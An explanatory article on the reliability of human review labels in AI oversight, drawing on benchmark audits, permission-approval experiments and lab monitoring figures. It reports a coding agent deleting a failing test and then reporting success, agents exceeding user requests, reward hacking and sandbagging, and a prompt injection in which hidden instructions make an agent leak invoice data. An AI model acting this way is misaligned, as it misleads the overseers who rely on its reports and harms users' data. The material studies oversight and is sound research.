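# When Should Human Review Labels Stop Being Treated as Ground Truth?

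## What does it mean to treat a human label as ground truth?

A human review label is a person's recorded judgement of one output of an AI system. It may be a category such as "correct" or "harmful", or a choice such as "answer A is better". The output may be a chatbot's reply, a piece of code, or a transcript, which is the log of what an AI agent reasoned, wrote and did during a task. The people who produce labels are called reviewers, and they may be an AI developer's employees, contractors, or crowdworkers who take on small jobs online. Developers use labels to train models, test them and supervise them in use. An oversight pipeline is the whole chain of people and programs that judge the outputs.

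Treating a human label as ground truth means storing it as the right answer and relying on it without checking it again. Most pipelines do this somewhere, which is reasonable because people usually ask for a label when they have no better answer. But reviewers are sometimes wrong, and nothing in a stored label shows whether it is correct.

### One label, four uses

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) includes a real transcript that a hurried reviewer could easily mislabel. A coding agent had to update a set of software tests, and it deleted one because it was failing. The agent noted the removal in its reasoning, then reported the tests as "converted" with a green tick. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce found severe misrepresentation of success like this in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

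Suppose a developer tells its reviewers to mark a transcript "harmful" if the agent misreports its own work. In one transcript the agent does this, but the reviewer reads the closing report, notices nothing wrong and marks the transcript "harmless". The developer can use this wrong label in four ways.

It can train a reward model, a model that predicts what reviewers would approve. Reward models are the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers train the reward model to give each answer a score, r, that fits those choices, commonly with the rule

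probability that reviewers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal scores mean a coin toss and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance of preference. The model in training then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a single-item label such as "harmless", the reward model predicts the chance that a reviewer would give that label. The deleted-test transcript goes in as an example of conduct to reward.

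The label can also become part of a benchmark's answer key. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had reviewers label a collection of agent transcripts in October 2025. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reused that collection to compare several models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as automated judges, meaning models that label outputs in place of a reviewer. In such a comparison, a model scores a point when its answer matches the stored human label. If the key listed the deleted-test transcript as "harmless", a model that read it carefully and answered "harmful" would score lower on it than a model that skimmed it as the reviewer did.

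The third use is scoring a monitor, an automated judge that checks an agent's actions and flags the bad ones. Two numbers measure how well a monitor or a human reviewer does this. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items it flags, and specificity is the share of truly acceptable items it leaves unflagged. When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the acceptable transcripts, a specificity of 95%, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Raising sensitivity further brought more false alarms.

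Wrong labels can distort a monitor's measured sensitivity and specificity. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts are truly bad. A monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 95%. Reviewers, however, label only the 10 most blatant of the 20 as bad. The monitor flags all 10, so its sensitivity measured against the reviewers' labels is 100%. It also flags 6 of the 10 bad transcripts that the reviewers missed, but these are counted as false alarms, so its measured specificity falls to 94.4%.

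*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. It also points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Finally, a label can approve a live action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes blocking an agent's actions before they do harm as a core approach to oversight, and says that a language model now commonly serves as the monitor. A pipeline can also hold an action until a person approves it. If the agent asks to merge its changes into the company's main code and the reviewer answers "harmless", the deletion takes effect at once. A wrong label matters more here than among thousands in a training set, because it alone decides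 whether the action goes ahead, and a correction may come after the damage.

### Ground truth, gold labels and agreement

Ground truth is the actual answer to the question being labeled, if one exists. A gold label is a label that a pipeline treats as ground truth, whether or not it is correct. In the deleted-test case, the ground truth is that the agent did not report its work accurately, but the gold label implies that it did.

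People blur the two terms because ground truth is often unavailable. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) remark in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if it were available for every item, nobody would need labels. Teams therefore use substitutes. They may have experts label a subset and use those answers as gold labels, or take the majority vote of several reviewers. People can still sometimes tell that a label is false without knowing the truth. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labeled "strawberry", which even people who could not name the tree can see is wrong.

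It is just as important to distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling of an item gives the same result, and validity is how well a label captures what it is meant to capture. For example, three reviewers of the deleted-test transcript might read only the closing report and all mark the transcript "harmless". If asked again a month later, they may well do the same. Their labels for this item would then be perfectly reliable but wrong.

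Agreement is therefore evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. Reviewers can agree because they share a false assumption or misunderstand the concept in the same way, and Harvey and colleagues add that vague instructions can lead everyone to label the same way. Most of the people they interviewed about managing labelling projects knew this but pursued high agreement anyway, because they felt outsiders would not accept their labels without it. Agreement is also practical to measure, since a team can calculate it for any categorising task with several reviewers per item, even when nobody knows the answer.

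### Questions with and without an answer of their own

All this assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the reviewer. Whether code works is a question of this kind. If ten reviewers say a program works and it crashes, all ten are wrong. But when a developer asks reviewers which reply they prefer, their preference is what the developer wants to learn. A reviewer might misread a reply or press the wrong button, but no outside fact could show that the preference itself is wrong.

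A label can become false when a pipeline collects it as an answer to one question and uses it to answer the other. A reviewer who prefers reply A because it is clear and confident has given a valid preference label. If the developer then reads "A is better" as "A is more accurate", the label may be false even if the record hasn't changed.

Many oversight labels combine questions of fact and value. Whether the agent deleted a test is a question of fact. How bad it is to delete one failing test and not mention it depends partly on what people value, and human judgement has an authority on such matters that it doesn't have on whether code runs. Harvey and colleagues describe a continuum, from identifying who is speaking in a video to judging what the speaker intends.

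### Labelling as measurement

Harvey and colleagues propose that teams think of labelling the way social scientists think of measurement. Harmfulness, like intelligence or poverty, can't be observed directly, so somebody has to define it and devise an instrument for it. In the first of their four stages, a team defines the concept explicitly. It then turns the definition into a procedure, such as written instructions and a form, which reviewers apply to particular items. Finally, the team examines whether the resulting labels are reliable and valid. Teams that store labels as ground truth tend to skimp on this last stage.

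The evidence for the proposal comes from a literature review and interviews. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality, dated 1972 to 2026, and found that they rarely explained how teams make the decisions that shape their labels. In November and December 2025, Harvey and colleagues therefore also interviewed ten people with experience of labelling projects. All ten were researchers based in North America, and nine had both managed projects and labelled items themselves. Ten interviews are enough to show what kinds of decision arise, but not how often those decisions go wrong across the industry.

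One of the interviews shows how a team can make its labels more reliable but less valid. A researcher's team was labelling court transcripts for gender stereotyping and could not agree whether to label each sentence or each exchange. They chose exchanges because that would improve agreement on the labels. But an exchange that made the same insinuation three times now counted only once, even though the repetition was part of the harm. Designers of agent oversight face a similar choice between labelling a whole transcript and labelling each action in it. A single "harmless" label for several hours of work may be easier to agree on, but it can hide one harmful action.

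Harvey and colleagues also distinguish five problems that can look alike because each produces labels that do not match the supposed truth. The table applies their definitions to the deleted-test transcript.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The reviewer did not follow the instructions | The instructions require a full reading, and the reviewer skips to the closing report | Retrain reviewers, give feedback, or remove some reviewers |
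| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | The instructions are silent on a deletion that the agent admits in its reasoning but leaves out of its report | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | The log leaves out file changes, so nobody can see that a test disappeared | Reprocess the data or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the reviewer's values, beliefs or assumptions | Asked how serious the deletion is, a reviewer who prizes thorough testing gives a harsher rating | Improve the instructions or the categories |
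| Identity | The wrong kind of reviewer produced the label | The developer wants to know whether human users trust the report, and a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer | Remove reviewers outside the intended group |

The remedies differ, so a wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of effort. Retraining reviewers, for example, will not restore file changes that the log never contained. Harvey and colleagues report that managers often treat every item with low agreement as reviewer error and reject the work without paying for it, although widespread disagreement more likely points to unclear instructions or inadequate data. They suggest two easy checks. The first is to add a "cannot tell" option, which helps separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. The second is to give the same reviewer the same item again after some time. If the reviewer's answer stays the same, that suggests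 the disagreement is subjective, and if it changes, that suggests another cause. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found this second check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research.

The definition of error is a little narrow for the oversight of capable AI systems. It fits a tired crowdworker who labels a text's mood from a few keywords, but not obviously an engineer who follows every instruction, has the complete transcript, and still misses a flaw because it is hard to see. "Error" is the closest category for the engineer's mistake, but the remedies listed under it assume the reviewer could have got the answer right with more care.

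A more basic difficulty came up in three of the ten interviews. These researchers believed that some of their items had no single right answer, but they still recorded one gold label for each of those items because the next step in their project needed one.

### How much people still review in late 2026

A rapidly growing volume of AI activity relies on human labels, and people at the leading AI companies now look at very little of it themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, published the report in November.

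Both numbers come from Anthropic's own disclosures. Pistillo and colleagues take the 50 from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and the 100,000 from that report and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The *Measurements* page came out on 17 September, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported it that day as part of an effort to help other labs track the same things. Pistillo and colleagues also take the flagging rate, one to two transcripts in every thousand, from the *Measurements* page. They use it to calculate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million.

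The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It also counts only dedicated safety review, so it excludes engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 company post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding-agent transcripts were sent for review. The two companies count different things, so their figures are hard to compare, but both shares are very small.

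The flagging rate also limits what one can conclude from Hall and Thompson's results. If monitors flag at most two transcripts in a thousand, their false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.2%, even if every flag is mistaken. Hall and Thompson measured their judges at a 5% false-alarm rate. A monitor with a much stricter threshold will probably miss more, so the "80%" and "nearly all" results do not apply to these monitors.

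People still supply other kinds of feedback in bulk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports on exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. These exchanges are not labels, and their number only hints at how much human work still goes into these systems.

The 50 transcripts a week are also far from a random sample. Monitors flag only some transcripts, further automated filters discard most of the flags, and AI-written summaries help determine what a person sees. If the monitor passes over the deleted-test transcript, no safety reviewer labels it. Anthropic can therefore use these labels to find out how many of the surviving flags were real, but not to measure the monitor's sensitivity, because the bad transcripts it missed are not in the stream.

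To measure sensitivity, both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions, so the correct label is known without a reviewer. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. It is even less clear what happens when a person reads one. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. They know of no published test in which either company planted flaws to see whether its reviewers would catch them.

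## How often are human review labels wrong?

There is no published error rate for AI companies' own safety reviewers, so the best evidence comes from two similar kinds of review. In one, experts check benchmark questions and answers offline, with the full material in front of them. In the other, users of AI agents decide live, often within seconds, whether an agent may run a command. Both groups make many mistakes. About one in six of the coding tasks that a well-run screening project approved later proved flawed, and in a large experiment on live approval, people let through roughly six of every seven dangerous commands.

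Audits of benchmarks check the labels against a second, slower review, which may also contain mistakes. Experiments on live approval mostly avoid this problem by planting items known to be bad, as the companies do with synthetic attacks.

### A coding benchmark with three reviewers per task

SWE-bench tests how well AI models fix real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, and the model has to change the code. A grading program then runs tests that the model has not seen and records "solved" only if all of them pass. Some of these tests came with the original human fix. They serve as the answer key, although programmers wrote them to check one particular fix rather than to grade other people's fixes.

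By 2024 OpenAI knew that some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three reviewers then labelled each task separately, on a scale from 0 to 3, for two faults: a description that left out something the solver needed, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels and dropped any task with a 2 or a 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Together with a few other checks, this eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI expected to lose some good tasks this way, but accepted that to be more confident in the 500 it published as SWE-bench Verified.

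Few labelling projects are as careful as the one behind SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, for reasons set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rechecked 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

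The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. A strong model will keep failing a task if its answer key is broken, so the figure can't be used as the error rate for the whole benchmark. A later section discusses the more general bias that comes from rechecking only disputed items. The audit found flaws in 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed.

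The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the other 362 tasks may have tests that pass solutions that don't work. o3 reliably solved those tasks, so their tests almost certainly accept some reasonable solutions, but an audit that starts from a model's failures will not find tests that are too lax.

The 82 tasks also give a rough estimate of how many flawed tasks the original reviewers missed. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they removed were flawed, there were at least 1,242 flawed tasks in all, and the three-person panels missed about 7% of them. If some of the removed tasks were fine, as OpenAI thought likely, the panels missed a larger share. So reviewers can catch most of the flaws and still pass a set in which one item in six is bad, when flaws are common to begin with. However, the engineers of 2026 may have applied a stricter standard than those of 2024, who could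 rate a fault as minor and keep the task.

### How a correct solution fails

One of the flawed tasks, pylint-4551, concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complains that it ignores type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user gives an example in which the variable `a` has a hint for text, and asks for the diagram to list it as `a : String`.

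The programmer who originally fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. Suppose a model writes a fix that reads the hints and draws the right diagram, but puts the code in an existing function or gives the new function another name. The test file then stops with an import error as soon as it loads, before any test checks the diagram, and the grading program records a failure. The problem report doesn't mention the name, so the model could only have passed by guessing or remembering it.

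Models may pass flawed tasks by remembering the original fixes, which are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact wording from the problem report, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report does not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection that a later version of the software had added it. On tasks like these, the wrong labels mean that a model gets credit for having seen the answer. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without such help, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, compared with the best reported score at the time of 80.9%.

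### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks drawn from the same kind of source. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw any of the automated analysis. They counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

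Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter had passed, and any flaws among those would raise both figures. The engineers judged 87% of the tasks they reviewed to be broken. They counted more broken tasks than the agents did, partly because careful reviewers disagree about what counts as "broken".

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Labels from these tasks wrongly favour the model, whereas those from pylint-4551 wrongly count against it. The two kinds of mistake may not cancel out in a model's score, and even if they did, training on the labels would still reward some bad code and penalise some good code.

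### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, with an answer key written by people. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried one of its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers in those subjects. The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, ran their own check and reported 18% in a revised version of the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

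Much of the gap seems to come from how many experts must reject an answer before it counts as wrong. The exam's makers asked several reviewers about each question and looked for a consensus. Sometimes one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that supported an answer the others had doubted. If one expert's objection had been enough to count an answer as wrong, the makers' figure would have risen to about 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, since both checks concentrated on a few subjects where errors had already been found.

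For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the supplied reasoning. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they strongly disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked flawed but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The team could not establish whether the remaining 689 were sound, and labelled them "uncertain".

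Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged, but the other 73% isn't necessarily wrong. An uncertain answer may be correct, and for some of the 1,143 revised questions, the team corrected only the supporting reasoning, which graders ignore when they score a model. The effect on scores is a better guide to how many of the errors matter. This table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each model answered correctly. In the table, "revised questions" are those whose wording or official answer changed.

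| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
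| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the whole exam, and between 30 and 40 on the revised questions. The ranking hardly changed, but Gemini's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many questions needed a correction that affects scores. If a model's results changed only on the revised questions, then

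gain on the whole exam = share of questions revised × gain on those questions.

For GPT-5.2, the gains are 9.95 and 38.04 points, which gives a share of 26%, and the shares for the other models are between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions probably had a defect in the wording or the official answer that Zhai and colleagues thought worth fixing, and more errors may remain among the uncertain questions. Some of the defects were only bad notation, but wrong answers were the most common kind of answer defect in all five subjects the team repaired.

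Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of their evidence, which could bias the corrected key towards what models tend to answer. Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose words that a main model accepts or rejects. Test-takers must say how often the main model accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because chips can round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The corrected answer is "always", because the chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that ratio is 1 for identical models. The correction is right about the algorithm, but the original author was describing something that can happen on real hardware, so one could fairly blame the disagreement on an ambiguous question.

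### Approving commands one at a time

People who supervise a coding agent rarely get the time that these auditors had. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission before it ran most commands. Each "yes" was a label recording that the user judged the command acceptable. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these requests for most individual users and small teams with "auto mode", in which a monitor checks commands and blocks the risky ones. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment comparing the monitor with people.

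Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while the monitor blocked 937 (89.0%).

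Anthropic also reported that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the monitor had allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A developer who stopped every command that either the person or the monitor flagged would catch 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the monitor catches alone.

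At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers might be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the monitor, but the testers caught 6. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to spot, so human review helped least with those commands.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, stopping about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Boredom is the obvious explanation, since almost every prompt before the planted one was harmless. But testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which might account for part of the fall.

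The 13.6% error rate may not apply to human approval in general. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify a change to that product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the study measured.

The experiment also has no figure for safe commands that people or the monitor wrongly blocked. This limits the comparison, because a useless monitor that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones from employees' work. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic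 collected those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so attentive people evidently catch some of them.

In that earlier article, Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review when stakes are high, and in August it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment compares the monitor with people's ordinary clicking, not with the best a person can do.

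People do often seem to approve permission prompts without reading them closely. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but that alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. However, they reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. By the model's grading, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

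### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can wrongly approve an action if they don't know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user needs to know what went into the file several steps earlier to see why they should refuse.

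Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six safe and six unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen. The simplest had a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of events. The fourth rearranged the facts from the third and added a sentence on what the action would do when combined with earlier steps.

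| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut the share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved by more than half, but they took twice as long and refused more safe requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. It is uncertain whether rearranging those facts helped further. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was a 7.9 percentage point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half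 of all the requests were unsafe, far more than in normal use, so these volunteers had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers did.

People without a software background face similar choices when an agent handles their email or shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and two of those seven involved reading private financial data or messages. One group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the agent acted. In this group, the agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, about 60% of the total, and participants had approved 133 of them at the time.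 In a second group, where participants approved or refused every action separately, the agent carried out about 40% of the unrequested actions.

These approvals may not all have been mistakes. A user may welcome an action they didn't ask for once the agent proposes it, and the user is the authority on that. This is much less likely when the action is a dangerous command that deletes someone's work.

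Supervision can also make people more careful. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment with websites designed to manipulate visitors, such as by hiding unwanted terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. As in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, catching more bad actions meant leaving more useful work undone. Some supervisors also missed actions because they kept switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen.

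Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing actions one by one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't count mistakes, but its results do mean that someone who reviews code carefully may still approve commands without much care.

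*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain anything. A log could accurately record these cases as "approved by user", but that would not show that the user had judged the action safe.

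### Checking finished work

Many reviewers rely on shortcuts even when they wait until an agent has finished and can take their time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code itself was hard to review.

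Two experiments measured how well people check finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested 12 employees of a technology firm on the output of an agent that had searched the web to answer questions. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. They had the agent's full record of steps and screenshots, free use of a browser, and about five minutes per answer. They used a standard display for half of the answers and, for the rest, a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

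With the standard display, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of the 24 right ones. In the terms used for monitors, that is a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 92%. With the new display, they again accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers but rejected none of the right ones. Overall accuracy went from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the standard one (3.6). In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's procedure had looked reasonable.

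Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied in more detail how people miss flaws. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

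In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did at least one check beyond the required ones. But in 23 of those cases, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

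In 35 cases the programmer produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those they looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the problem but failed to fix it. Participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and only 8% in the hardest one. They also improved with practice, fixing 28% of the silent defects before the researchers told them how they had done on the first three tasks and 51% afterward, although their confidence stayed about the same. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57%.

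## Does using experts solve the problem?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did, but still left many in place. Hiring experts reduces errors caused by reviewers' lack of training in the subject. It does much less to reduce disagreement between experts, and it may not help at all when an AI system is better at the task than any expert a developer can hire.

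### Experts and lay reviewers

The best-known comparison of experts and outsiders on the same questions is *GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Hou and colleagues. They commissioned hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. People who had a PhD in the question's field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly. People with similar qualifications in other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

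The gap between experts and outsiders is wider here than it would be in most review work, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not. Still, clever reviewers with plenty of time and a search engine did only a little better than chance outside their own field. The experts' own accuracy rose only to 74% even when Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

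GPQA is now mostly obsolete as a test of models, since the best ones have scored above 90% on its most carefully vetted subset since late 2025. If a pipeline used one expert's answers to questions like these as gold labels, it would often mark a model's correct answers as wrong.

### Experts and other experts

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians judged whether a model's reply met a stated criterion, such as one about referring the user to emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Only two physicians had graded the reply in 94% of cases, so most disagreements were one against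 one, with no majority.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The physicians, using their medical judgement, therefore disagreed only about 36% less often than chance would predict. Statisticians call this reduction kappa. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

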